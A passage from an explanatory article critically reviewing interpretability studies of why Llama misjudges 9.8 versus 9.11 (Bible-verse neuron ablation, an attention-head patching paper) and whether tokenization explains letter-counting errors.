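| Bible verses | 76% |
| Combined set from several concepts | 77% in the text, 79% in the chart |

The write-up doesn't explain why the text and the chart differ on the combined set. The difference is about 26 questions, and with either figure, switching off the combined set helped little more than switching off the Bible-verse neurons alone.

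Switching off the Bible-verse neurons added about 270 correct answers and removed nearly half of the errors. Sampling error for 1,280 independent questions would be about 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to explain this change. Switching off random sets of 500 neurons didn't have the same effect, so the Bible-verse set contains neurons that affect how Llama answers these questions.

Switching off neurons for software versions helped less, although versions were a more popular explanation than verses in 2024. Switching off neurons for climbing didn't help at all, even though the American scale for rock climbs runs 5.9, 5.10, 5.11, in the same order as verses. So switching off a concept's neurons apparently doesn't help just because the concept puts 11 after 9. But Llama may have few neurons for climbing grades, or none that respond to decimals in a maths question.

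The researchers left the September 11 neurons out of this test. The number 9.11 appears in only four of the 320 possible pairs, or about 16 of the 1,280 questions if each pair came up equally often. An association with the attacks therefore can't explain most of the errors in this test, though it may have made comparing 9.11 with 9.9 harder. Testing that would require asking about 9.11 many times in different wordings, with and without the September 11 neurons switched off.

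The same questions could also have tested the date explanation. The number 14.13 isn't a date in either the American or the European order, because there is no 13th or 14th month. If Llama made mistakes because it read the numbers as dates, it should have done better on pairs such as 14.8 and 14.13 than on pairs such as 9.8 and 9.12. Breaking down the existing answers by number would show whether it did.

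### Did the model get better at comparing decimals?

In every pair, the larger number is the one with a single digit after the decimal point. A model that came to prefer shorter numbers would therefore correctly answer more questions about which number is larger, without being any better at comparing decimals.

Whether a preference for short numbers could explain the rise to 76% depends on how the questions were worded. There were 320 pairs and 1,280 questions, so each pair probably appeared in four versions. A model that always named the shorter number would score 100% if all four versions asked for the larger number, but 50% if two of them asked for the smaller. In the second case, the preference couldn't explain the rise. Transluce's *observatory* (2024), the lab's published code, includes Monitor and the description generator, but its README doesn't mention a script for this test.

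A fairly small shift in preference towards the shorter number would be enough to raise accuracy from 55% to 76%. If all the questions asked for the larger number, and the gap between the model's scores for the two answers followed a bell curve across questions, shifting every gap by about 0.6 standard deviations would produce that rise.

The test didn't include pairs such as 9.2 and 9.35, in which the longer number is larger. Such pairs would show whether the shift had happened. On the same assumptions, a model that got 90% of them right before the shift would get about 76% right after it. If the ablation had instead stopped the model from comparing decimals in the wrong way, its accuracy on these pairs should stay high.

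Llama's starting accuracy of 55%, which is close to guessing, also needs an explanation. A model that always put decimals in the order of Bible verses would get all of these questions wrong, whether they asked for the larger or the smaller number. Llama may have used verse order on some questions and decimal order on others. It may also have had a tendency unrelated to size, such as choosing the number that came first. That alone would produce 50% correct answers if the larger number came first in half of the questions. Separate results for questions with the larger number first and those with the smaller number first would show whether Llama had such a tendency and whether the ablation weakened it.

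Random neurons are a weak control, because a random set of 500 may contain hardly any that matter for comparing numbers. A stricter control would use 500 neurons with unrelated descriptions but with activations and attributions on these questions similar to those of the Bible-verse and date neurons.

Setting neurons to zero is also a crude intervention. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a later paper from Transluce and Stanford, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that zeroing can produce activations outside the model's normal range. They mostly use mean ablation, which sets a neuron to its average activation over a collection of texts. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.8 and rises to 1.0 on a decimal question. Mean ablation removes only the 0.2 specific to the question, while zeroing removes the full 1.0. Part of the effect in the Monitor test may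 therefore come from removing a constant contribution that these neurons make to all kinds of text.

Arora and colleagues also measure how much of a behaviour a set of neurons accounts for. Let *m* be the strength of the behaviour, for example the model's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one. They calculate

faithfulness = [*m*(only the set intact) − *m*(everything ablated)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(everything ablated)]

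and

completeness = [*m*(the set ablated) − *m*(everything ablated)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(everything ablated)].

If the set of neurons is responsible for the whole behaviour, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0. Suppose *m*, the push towards the wrong answer, is 1.0 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If ablating the Bible-verse neurons lowers *m* to 0.4, completeness is 0.4, so 40% of the push remains. If *m* is 0.2 when only these neurons are intact, faithfulness is 0.2, so they can't produce much of the error on their own.

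The Monitor test measured only what happened when the researchers switched off the set of neurons, and it counted correct answers instead of measuring differences in score. Llama still got 24% of the questions wrong with the Bible-verse neurons off, so something else must also contribute to the error.

Arora and colleagues also show how to search for important neurons without choosing a concept beforehand. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They ranked neurons with RelP, an attribution method much like the one in Monitor, except that it replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations when calculating the gradient. About 200 of the top-ranked neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0. Researchers could use this method to find the neurons that most influence the model's answers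 to the decimal questions, then check how many of them have descriptions about the Bible.

### Misreading or distraction

The Monitor researchers said that they hadn't run detailed controls and that the result might be overfitted. The idea of Bible verses came from one decimal question, and the larger test used more questions of the same kind, so switching off the same neurons may not help with comparisons in other forms.

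They also suggested that the model might be distracted because too many concepts were active at once. Under the popular explanation, Llama misreads decimals as verses, so its errors should always follow verse order. If unrelated concepts only interfere with the comparison, Llama should also become less reliable on pairs like 9.2 and 9.35, where decimal order and verse order agree. Distraction would fit an accuracy of 55%, since interference should push a model towards guessing, and it would fit the finding that removing neurons for more than one concept can help.

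The researchers also cautioned that neurons can have several roles. A neuron that responds strongly to Bible verses might also help process numbers, so switching it off could change how the model compares decimals even if the model never treats them as verses. How likely this is depends on how well the description "Bible verses" fits these neurons.

### How reliable are the neuron descriptions?

Choi and colleagues had the explainer write 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, and kept the best of each set. They scored the candidates with a "simulator", a version of Llama that they had trained to predict a neuron's activation on each token from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none.

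On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise each description to improve its score. But the simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions, which may have favoured the automatic ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that they hadn't trained for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones.

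So the machine describes neurons about as well as a person does under these conditions, but neither is very accurate. For one neuron, predictions with a correlation of 0.61 would account for about 37% of the variation in its activation, and predictions with a correlation of 0.38 would account for about 14%.

An example from Choi and colleagues shows how a neuron's description can be wrong. A neuron in the last layer responded to fragments of words such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The best description listed such fragments and scored 0.86, while another, "mentions of stability and reliability", scored 0.08. The neuron was responding to spelling rather than meaning. A "Bible verse" neuron might likewise respond to the form of a reference, two numbers with a punctuation mark between them, whatever the subject.

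The scoring caught the mistake in the stability example, but it would be less likely to catch this one. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 excerpts with very high activations and five random ones. If the top 20 were all Bible references, the scoring could reveal that "Bible verses" was too narrow only if a random excerpt contained a price or clock time. If 1% of all excerpts did, the chance of finding at least one among the five would be about 5%.

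*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) criticises this way of choosing excerpts. It tests the metrics researchers use to score descriptions by removing correct labels or adding wrong ones and checking whether the score falls, as it should. Most of the common metrics fail at least one of these two checks. The paper says researchers shouldn't rely solely on some metrics, including those that use a mixture of top and random excerpts.

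The problem is especially serious for the decimal error, because a decimal question may activate these neurons only moderately. Choi and colleagues report that neurons with high attribution often activate below the range the descriptions cover. Such a neuron's description may be accurate for the passages that activate it most, but of little use for understanding its role in the question at hand.

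In Monitor, they also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that the reason might be superposition, where a model uses the same neurons for several concepts because it has more concepts than neurons. If so, activity in a Bible neuron during a maths question doesn't show that the model is treating the question as one about the Bible.

Switching off Bible-verse neurons may have worked better than switching off software-version neurons partly because of how the explainer described neurons that respond to both. A neuron that responds to both Bible references and release notes gets a description based on whichever activates it more strongly. If that is the Bible references, the neuron goes into the Bible-verse set, and the version set loses a neuron that belongs there just as much.

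An earlier test of machine-written descriptions gave worse results. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts its description covered and on no others, and they intervened on the neurons to test whether these carried the described concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Choi and colleagues cite this work as a reason to improve the method. Their descriptions score much higher than the older ones, which averaged 0.151, though differences in the models and texts account for some of the gap. They don't report a similar causal test of the new descriptions.

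Even an accurate description of a neuron would cover only when it is active, not what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron that detects Bible verses might make a colon, a higher verse number, or a quotation more likely to come next. Only some of these effects would help the model put verses in order.

### Experiments that would test the verse explanation

The most direct experiment would be to increase the activations of the Bible-verse neurons instead of switching them off. Researchers could take questions that Llama answers correctly, such as 9.8 against 9.11 in a wording it gets right, and raise the activations step by step. If these neurons make the model read decimals as verses, it should choose 9.11 more often as the activations rise. Raising other neurons by the same amount should have less effect. The researchers would also have to test 9.2 against 9.35, where 9.35 is both the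 larger decimal and the later verse. A model that orders the numbers as verses should still choose 9.35, while a distracted model should make more mistakes.

This experiment can't distinguish a preference for verse order from a preference for longer numbers, since 9.11 and 9.35 are both the longer number and the later verse. Researchers could distinguish them by switching the neurons off and asking whether verse 8 or verse 11 comes later in a chapter, and then which comes earlier. If the neurons help the model put verses in order, it should get worse at both questions. If they only push it towards longer numbers, it should get worse at naming the later verse but better at naming the earlier one.

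Researchers could also switch the neurons off while the model compares numbers too large to be verses, such as 230.8 and 230.11. If accuracy improves on this pair as much as on 9.8 against 9.11, the neurons probably respond to decimals or pairs of numbers in general. All the numbers in the Monitor test were small enough to be chapters and verses, so its results can't settle this.

Activation patching could test whether Llama reads the numbers as Bible verses without relying on the neuron descriptions. The researchers would give Llama two prompts with the same digits, one about verses and one about decimals, and copy internal vectors from the verse prompt into the decimal prompt. They would first look for a place where this made the model choose 9.11. They would then repeat the patch but keep the Bible-verse neurons at their values from the decimal prompt. If the model went back to 9.8, those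 neurons would be carrying the verse reading. The experiment would not show whether the same thing happens when the prompt doesn't mention verses, which is when the error occurs.

Arora and colleagues did something similar with a question that takes two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They found small sets of neurons that represented the state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer. This is stronger evidence for a description of what neurons represent than a rise in accuracy is, because the description predicts which new answer the model should give. The verse explanation also makes such predictions, but the Monitor test checked only whether accuracy improved on pairs where decimal order and verse order differ.

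None of these experiments would show that the Bible in the training data caused the error. For that, researchers would have to train one model with Bible references in its data and one without.

### How the finding spread

Later accounts of the study left out many of its qualifications. In December 2024, Transluce co-founder Jacob Steinhardt gave a talk called *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The talk's abstract says that the team used Monitor to understand "why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11". It doesn't mention the missing controls or the possibility of distraction, though an abstract has little room for either. It also refers to language models in general, while the experiment used one small model.

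Many more people probably heard about the result from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who makes popular educational videos. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy (2025) showed a chatbot answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and noted that its answer could vary between attempts. He passed on what the research team had told him, and said he hadn't read the paper. In his account, neurons that usually respond to Bible verses become active, and he described the association as "cognitively very distracting" for the model. He added that the error wasn't fully understood.

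Karpathy kept some of the uncertainty and the idea of distraction. He described which neurons were active, which is only a correlation, but left out the best evidence, that switching them off had improved the answers. He also said that the researchers had studied the problem "in depth", although they had described their own tests as lacking detailed controls.

His example was also different from theirs. Transluce had asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 9.8 and 9.11, and could switch off its neurons because Meta publishes the model. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT-4o because it isn't open. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum, asked in a comment on Transluce's founding letter how the tools would work on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The letter says that Transluce's tools as a whole extend to these models, but the experiment with Bible-verse neurons covered only Llama, so GPT-4o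 may make the same mistake for another reason.

Another reader applied the method to letter counting and reported that Llama counted the r's in "berry" correctly once neurons related to rupees were suppressed.

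## Can the decimal error be repaired in one layer of attention?

Transluce changed Llama's answers by switching off neurons, which are in the MLP part of each layer. A later paper, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), reports a repair in the attention part of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested mostly on one question, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" It reports that Llama's answer depends on the layout of the prompt, and that copying a single layer's attention output from a working prompt into a failing one corrects the answer every time. It also claims that only the even-numbered attention heads in that layer can do this, and that at least eight of them are needed.

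The paper contradicts itself on several of these points, and some of its numbers are impossible as described, though parts of it may still be right.

### One question in three formats

The plain format puts "Answer:" after the question. The question-and-answer format puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on a new line after it. The chat format uses Llama's official template, which has hidden markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Sandoval reports that Llama was wrong 0% of the time in the plain format and 100% in the question-and-answer format. For the chat format, the paper gives 95% in one place and 100% in another.

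Each of these percentages comes from 1,000 runs at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time, so the 1,000 runs amount to one result and don't test other numbers or wordings. The 95% is also hard to explain, because the rate should be either 0 or 100%. An appendix table of other models has a similar problem. Sandoval ran each model ten times, which can only give multiples of 10%, but five of the table's 12 error rates end in a 5.

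It is still quite plausible that the format matters. ChatGPT and Kimi reportedly changed their answers when users added a few words, and Yuchi and colleagues found that changing the prompt affected how several models compared numbers, with the largest effect on Llama 2. Anyone who can run Llama could test the claim in a few minutes.

The plain and question-and-answer formats differ both before and after the question. Two more prompts would show which difference matters, one with "Q:" and "Answer:", the other with no prefix and "A:". Attention heads can only read earlier positions, so the "Q:" can affect how Llama processes the tokens of 9.8 and 9.11, but the ending can't. If the ending alone decided the answer, Llama would be processing the two numbers the same way in the working and failing prompts, and the error would arise later, when the model uses them to answer.

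Using the logit lens, Sandoval found that the working and failing runs diverge at layer 25 of 32. At that layer, the token "9" had a probability of 22.2% with the plain prompt (58.5% in a figure caption) and 0.3% with the question-and-answer prompt, where "both" was more likely. The paper treats "9" as the start of the right answer, 9.8, but it is also the start of the wrong one, because Llama splits 9.11 into "9", the point and "11", as Ni describes. The result therefore shows that the plain prompt makes Llama more likely to begin with a number, and the question-and-answer prompt with a word. Testing which number is more likely would require letting the model write "9." and then comparing the scores for "8" and "11".

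### Copying from the working prompt

The main experiment uses activation patching to copy activations from the plain prompt into the question-and-answer prompt. Sandoval first copied a layer's entire output, trying layers 20 to 30, and Llama produced strings such as "://://php" instead of an answer. The paper concludes that a whole layer's output can't be moved from one format to the other because their internal representations are incompatible.

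This conclusion doesn't follow. If a researcher copied the complete residual stream after layer 25, at every position, all later layers would receive the same input as in the plain run and predict the same first token. The first word changed from a sensible one to gibberish, so the copy was probably incomplete or misplaced.

The appendix suggests how this could happen. The prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval copied vectors position by position up to the end of the shorter one. "Q:" takes up two tokens, so each part of the question comes two positions later in the question-and-answer prompt. The vector for the 8 in 9.8 would overwrite the vector for the 9 before the point, and the other copied vectors would be misaligned in the same way. The last two positions of the longer prompt, "A" and the colon, would keep their old values, even though the model begins its answer from that colon.

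In the next experiment, Sandoval replaced only the attention output and let the layer's MLP process the result. Patching layers 6 to 9 either left the error in place or gave ambiguous answers. Patching layer 10 gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs, and patching layers 11 to 28 gave the wrong one. Replacing only the output of layer 10's MLP didn't help. The reverse patch, from the failing prompt into the plain one, made Llama choose 9.11 every time.

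An effect in both directions is better evidence than a repair alone, but there are only two likely answers, so a patch that merely disturbs the model could flip either of them. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for this kind of research, warns that patching can create activations outside the model's normal range. A useful control would be to copy layer 10's attention output from a plain-format question about something else, such as the capital of France. If Llama then also answered 9.8, the repair would not depend on comparing numbers.

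It is also unclear what exactly Sandoval copied. For one head, the result at position *i* is

output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* **v***ⱼ*,

where *aᵢⱼ* is the weight that the head gives to position *j*, and **v***ⱼ* is the information it takes from there. The weights together are the head's attention pattern. Some passages of the paper describe copying the attention output, others the pattern. Copying the output brings over information from the other prompt, possibly including which number is larger. Copying the pattern only changes where the heads look, and they still read the failing prompt's own information. A repair by pattern alone would be more interesting, because nobody would have handed the model the answer.

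Sandoval first suspected that the formatting tokens take up too much of the model's attention. They accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one. But varying this share between 40% and 60% didn't affect the error, so Sandoval rejected the idea and treated the difference as a symptom. The paper deserves credit for this test, because the correlation alone would have made a plausible explanation.

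### Five pairs of numbers

To see whether the repair works for other numbers, Sandoval tried five pairs.

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Success of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | 100% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not applicable |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | 0% |

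According to the paper's text, the error appears in 80% of the pairs, and the patch works whenever it appears. In the table, the error appears in two of the five pairs, and the patch repairs one of them, the pair on which Sandoval developed the method.

The paper suggests that the patch fails on 10.9 and 10.11 because Llama tokenizes two-digit numbers differently. But Llama has a single token for 10, just as it has for 9, so it splits both 10.11 and 9.11 into three tokens.

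Llama got three of the five pairs right in the format that is supposed to cause the error, and this result is more informative than the paper's discussion suggests. A model that always compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would get all five wrong, and one that always used verse order would get at least four wrong, since almost no Bible chapter has a verse 85. Llama's mixed results fit Transluce's larger test, where its accuracy was 55% and it also made the mistake on only some pairs. An explanation of the error in Llama should account for why 9.11 causes trouble and 8.12 doesn't, although the difference could easily be due to chance because each question was tested with only one wording.

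### Eight even heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval patched different subsets and reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads repair the answer, while seven or fewer never do. No combination of odd-numbered heads repaired it in these tests, even all 16 together. The paper concludes that even heads compare numbers and odd heads do other work.

Other passages contradict this. The introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success. That claim may predate the subset tests, since a later passage says that all 32 had "appeared necessary" before them. The results for single heads are harder to reconcile. A table gives them a success rate of 0%, but a figure caption gives every even head 100% when used alone, then says that one to seven heads always fail.

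Two details about layer 10 don't fit the parity rule either. The head whose attention differs most between the working and failing formats is number 27, which is odd. And 59% of the heads, or 19 of the 32, reportedly show "bug fixing patterns". Only 16 heads are even, so at least three of those 19 must be odd.

The reported amount of testing is also implausible. Sandoval describes testing every combination of one to 16 heads, separately for even and odd heads, with 50 runs each. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16, so the even sets of eight alone would require 643,500 runs, and all the combinations would require about 6.55 million. Sandoval reports "n > 3000 total trials" and four to five hours of computing on one graphics card, one prompt at a time. Finishing 6.55 million runs in five hours would mean about 364 answers a second. The card has to read the model's weights for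 every token, and each read would take roughly 8 milliseconds. Perhaps Sandoval tested only a sample of the combinations, but then the claim that any eight even heads are enough is an extrapolation.

The paper also reports that the repair never worked when less than 60% of the attention pattern was replaced, and always worked from 60% up. Sandoval varied the share in steps of ten percentage points, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 50% and 60%. One would expect a sharp jump from a single question at temperature 0 even if the model's preference shifts smoothly from 9.11 to 9.8, because the printed answer changes only when the score for 9.8 overtakes the score for 9.11. Recording the difference between the two scores at each step would show whether anything inside the model changes abruptly.

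### The features behind the threshold

Sandoval uses features from a sparse autoencoder to explain why the repair needs eight even heads. He claims that a correct comparison requires five numerical features to be active, including a "magnitude comparator" and a "decimal handler". Each even head contributes to two or three of these features. According to Sandoval, eight heads guarantee all five features, while seven guarantee only four.

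Having five features to cover doesn't explain why the repair needs eight heads. Choosing one contributing head for each feature would cover them all with at most five heads, so some sets of five should repair the error, but the paper reports that every set smaller than eight fails. The threshold could be higher if each feature needed several heads at once, but Sandoval doesn't propose this.

In the paper's wider account, the two formats share two of their 20 most active features at layer 7 and 16 at layer 10, but some of the shared features are too strong in the failing format. The two main examples are feature 25523, which the paper labels a detector of the question-and-answer format, at 1.53 times its normal strength, and feature 22441, labeled a detector of question prefixes, at 1.64 times. The appendix lists the same two feature numbers with almost the same ratios, but places them at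 layer 13 and describes them as features for processing numbers. Each layer has its own sparse autoencoder, so the same feature number refers to unrelated features at the two layers, and at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

Sandoval acknowledges that the feature labels are based on when the features are active, and that nobody has tested them by switching the features off. The objection to Transluce's neuron descriptions applies here too, and Sandoval's paper also gives no scores for how well the labels fit.

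### Why a head's number should not matter

Even without these contradictions, a rule about even and odd heads would be very surprising, because a head's number is close to an arbitrary name. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write this out. If one reorders the heads, moving each head's weights along with it, the attention output is exactly the same:

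Σ*ᵢ* head*ᵢ*(*X*) = Σ*ᵢ* head*π*(*i*)(*X*)

for any reordering *π*. One could therefore swap heads 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, and get a model that behaves identically but in which every even head has become odd. Training starts from random weights and has no reason to prefer one numbering to another.

Llama slightly restricts how its heads can be reordered. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of the models, gives the 8B version 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head can find at each position and what it copies from there. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), who worked with Llama models in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, explain that all heads in a group share one set of keys. Heads 0 to 3 form one group, heads 4 to 7 the next, and so on. A single head can't move to another group,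 but whole groups can change places, and the four heads within a group can swap freely.

This arrangement doesn't make a parity rule more likely. Every group contains two even and two odd heads, and all four share the same keys and values. Suppose that training had produced 16 heads for comparing numbers, two in each group. Only one of the six possible pairs in a group consists of both even heads, so the chance that all 16 would be even-numbered is 1 in 6⁸, or about 1 in 1.7 million. If the 16 heads were spread unevenly over the groups, they couldn't all be even, because each group has only two even heads.

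A regular pattern in head numbers is more likely to come from a mistake in the code, such as assigning parts of the output to the wrong heads. A simple check would be to swap neighbouring heads in the model's weights, confirm that its answers stay the same, and repeat the experiment. The effect belongs to the heads if the working ones are now odd-numbered, and comes from the code if they are still even-numbered.

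No independent replication of the parity rule appears to have been published. Sandoval links to an anonymous code repository, but the links to the saved activations and the online demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". Sandoval's university, NYU Tandon, repeats the claim in a notice, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, and wrongly says that the repair improved accuracy by 60%. The only 60% figure in the repair results is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced. NYU Tandon also suggests that the repair leaves overall performance intact, which the paper doesn't test.

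The format effect and the repair at layer 10 don't depend on the parity rule, so they could hold even if the rule is wrong. Replicating them would take a few hundred number pairs in each format, with the positions of the two prompts properly aligned. It would also require establishing which prompt fails, because the main text lists the question with "Q:" and "A:" as the failing format, while a passage in the appendix prints the same prompt as the working one.

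### What a successful patch can reveal

If the repair replicates, it will show that layer 10's attention carries something that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer, but not what that something is or where it came from.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two tests. Copying part of a correct run into a failing one tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the right behaviour, while copying from the failing run into the correct one tests whether the part is necessary. The tests can pick out different components. In the guide's example, an attention head and a neuron work together to continue a text containing the words "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover the answer, but the head and the two words are also necessary because the neuron depends on them. A part that repairs the answer may therefore only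 pass on what earlier parts computed.

In the decimal case, earlier layers might detect the question-and-answer format, and layer 10 might pass this information to the positions where Llama computes its answer. Patching layer 10 would then repair the error, even though the cause lies in what the earlier layers detect or in what the later ones do with it. The copied activations might also already contain the result of the comparison, that the first number is larger. In that case, the repair would not show why Llama got the answer wrong.

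A different source prompt would help tell these cases apart. Researchers could copy from the plain-format question "Which is bigger: 9.2 or 9.35?", where the right answer is the second number, into the failing question about 9.8 and 9.11, where it is the first. Llama should output 9.8 if the patch carries over a better way of comparing, but still output 9.11 if it carries over the choice of the second number.

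Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, ran much more thorough tests on another kind of mathematical mistake, in which a model writes a plus for a minus, or the reverse, in an otherwise correct calculation. They fixed the criteria for success in advance, chose their targets on 1,000 solutions and tested them on 2,253 new ones. They also tried random directions and other layers, which had no effect. On Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting one direction from the residual stream reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems. In Microsoft's Phi-4, they could locate where the sign is determined just as clearly, but the same intervention changed almost nothing, apparently because about 15 layers contribute to the sign.

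So a change can fail even at a well-established location, which means that a failed change doesn't show the location is wrong. Sandoval concludes too much from such failures. In one experiment, Sandoval picked eight neurons that were more active in the failing format and steered them towards their values in the working one. The error remained, and Sandoval took this as strong evidence that it can't be separated from correct reasoning. But most of these neurons had nearly the same activation in both formats, so they may have been the wrong ones to change.

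### What this means for the Bible-verse explanation

Sandoval comes closest to testing Transluce's result with those eight neurons. Sandoval chose them based on the difference between formats, whereas Transluce chose 500 neurons by their descriptions, and Sandoval doesn't report whether any of the eight respond to Bible verses. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the verse explanation.

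The Bible-verse explanation has to fit the effect of the prompt format. The plain prompt contains the same digits as the failing one, so it should trigger the same associations with verses and dates in Llama. If the Bible-verse neurons are just as active on the plain prompt, their activity alone isn't enough to cause the error. If they are much less active, the explanation gains some support, but it then has to account for why adding "Q:" or "A:" would make them more active.

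The repair at layer 10 could also be used to test the Bible-verse explanation. Researchers could apply the patch and record the activity of the Bible-verse neurons in later layers. If the patch works by stopping Llama from reading the numbers as verses, these neurons should become less active, and resetting them to their values from before the patch should bring back the wrong answer. If the answer stays right, the patch must be correcting the error in some other way.

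## Does tokenization predict which words a model miscounts?

The usual explanation of the "strawberry" error is tokenization. Barolo, for instance, writes that models got the count wrong because they never received the word as a sequence of letters. The strongest version of this explanation is that a model has to learn the spelling of each of its 100,000 or more tokens from text that rarely spells words out.

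The tokenization explanation combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the input doesn't contain individual letters, which is true by design except where a token is a single letter. The second is that the model doesn't know which letters a word contains, which researchers can check by asking it to spell the word. The third is that the way a word is split into tokens causes the model to miscount its letters. If so, some kinds of split should produce more errors than others.

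A model can count letters correctly even though they are missing from the input. *Understanding LLM Failures* makes this point with a short proof that letter counts add up across tokens. For the r's in "strawberry", split as "st", "raw" and "berry",

*r*(strawberry) = *r*(st) + *r*(raw) + *r*(berry) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a model could in principle store how often each letter occurs in each token and add up the entries it needs. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens and 26 letters, that would take about 3.3 million small numbers, which is not much for a model with eight billion parameters. If "strawberry" is a single token, the model would only need to look up one entry.

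### Do models know the spelling of their tokens?

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, tested whether models' token vectors contain spelling information before any layer has processed them. They trained a small character-level model on 32,000 tokens to spell each token from its vector alone, then tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens perfectly from the vectors of GPT-2 Medium and 31.8% from those of RoBERTa-Large, both older models. It spelled none from random vectors.

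Part of this success came from related words, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed tokens closely related to the test tokens from the training set, the scores fell to 16.5% and 17.7%. Those scores are still far above zero, so the vectors must contain some information about spelling.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it*, asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter at all. They report a score of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model, where guessing scores about 50. That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, note that it appears to cover only the letter z, and that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do well by detecting a token's length. After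 they matched the lengths, probes on GPT-J were right 84.0% of the time across all letters.

Models seem to learn spellings partly because tokenizers are inconsistent. Kaushal and Mahowald show that "dictionary" is one token after a space but two, "d" and "ictionary", without one, and that plurals and misspellings split in other ways. They estimate that a long word and its variants have over 200 different splits in a large collection of text. A model that has learned the letters in the tokens can connect these different splits.

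To test this idea, they trained simple word-vector models on text in which they randomly varied how words were split into tokens. The letter-detection score rose from 63.2 to 66.0 when they gave 5% of the words an unusual split, but dropped to 62.3 when they did this to half the words, perhaps because the model then saw each token too rarely. The effect is small, but it comes from changing the training data.

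Sato and Sasano found that a model can learn some information about spelling from the way the tokenizer splits text. They trained a small model on text in which they had replaced every letter at random, so that no real words were left. Probes still detected letters in its tokens 58.2% of the time. The tokenizer joins letters in a fixed order, which affects which tokens can follow each other, and the model apparently learned these patterns. When Sato and Sasano removed them in a further experiment, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 50.1%, which is chance.

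A more direct test is to ask a model to spell. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models a few examples and had them spell single tokens of five or more letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of its 19,724 test tokens perfectly, while Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86% perfectly. So the claim that models don't know the letters is mostly wrong for Llama 3 8B, at least for tokens of this kind, but partly right for Amber.

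Yet the chat version of Llama 3 8B answered only 34.6% of letter-counting questions correctly in Xu and Ma's study. The words were different, and many probably had several tokens, but the gap is large.

A model spelling a word writes one letter at a time and can use the letters it has already written to find the next, but a model asked to count a letter that answers "two" straight away needs all the relevant letters at once. Hiraoka and Inui found that a token's starting vector mainly reveals the first letter, and that later layers recover the others while the model is spelling. Tokenization could therefore make counting harder even for a model that can spell the word perfectly.

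### Two ten-letter words

Whether the split of a word causes the error depends on what the model does with the tokens. "Dictionary" and "schematics" both have ten letters. Kaushal and Mahowald split the first into "d" and "ictionary", and the second into "sche", "mat" and "ics", so the two i's in "dictionary" are in the same token and the two c's in "schematics" are in different tokens. The correct count is two in both cases, but different explanations of the error predict different answers.

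| What the model does | i's in "dictionary" | c's in "schematics" |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the tokens that contain the letter | 1 | 2 |
| Knows the count in each token, but reports only the largest | 2 | 1 |
| Recognises the letter, but usually answers "one" | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows the popular account of "strawberry", in which the model counts one "r" each in "raw" and "berry". Such a model would miscount a letter that occurs twice in one token, but not a letter that occurs once in each of two tokens. In the bottom row, how the word is split into tokens makes no difference.

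Comparing one pair of words isn't enough to show whether tokenization predicts miscounts, because the words also differ in meaning, frequency and the letter being counted. But the same comparison is possible with thousands of words.

### Repeated letters matter more than the number of tokens
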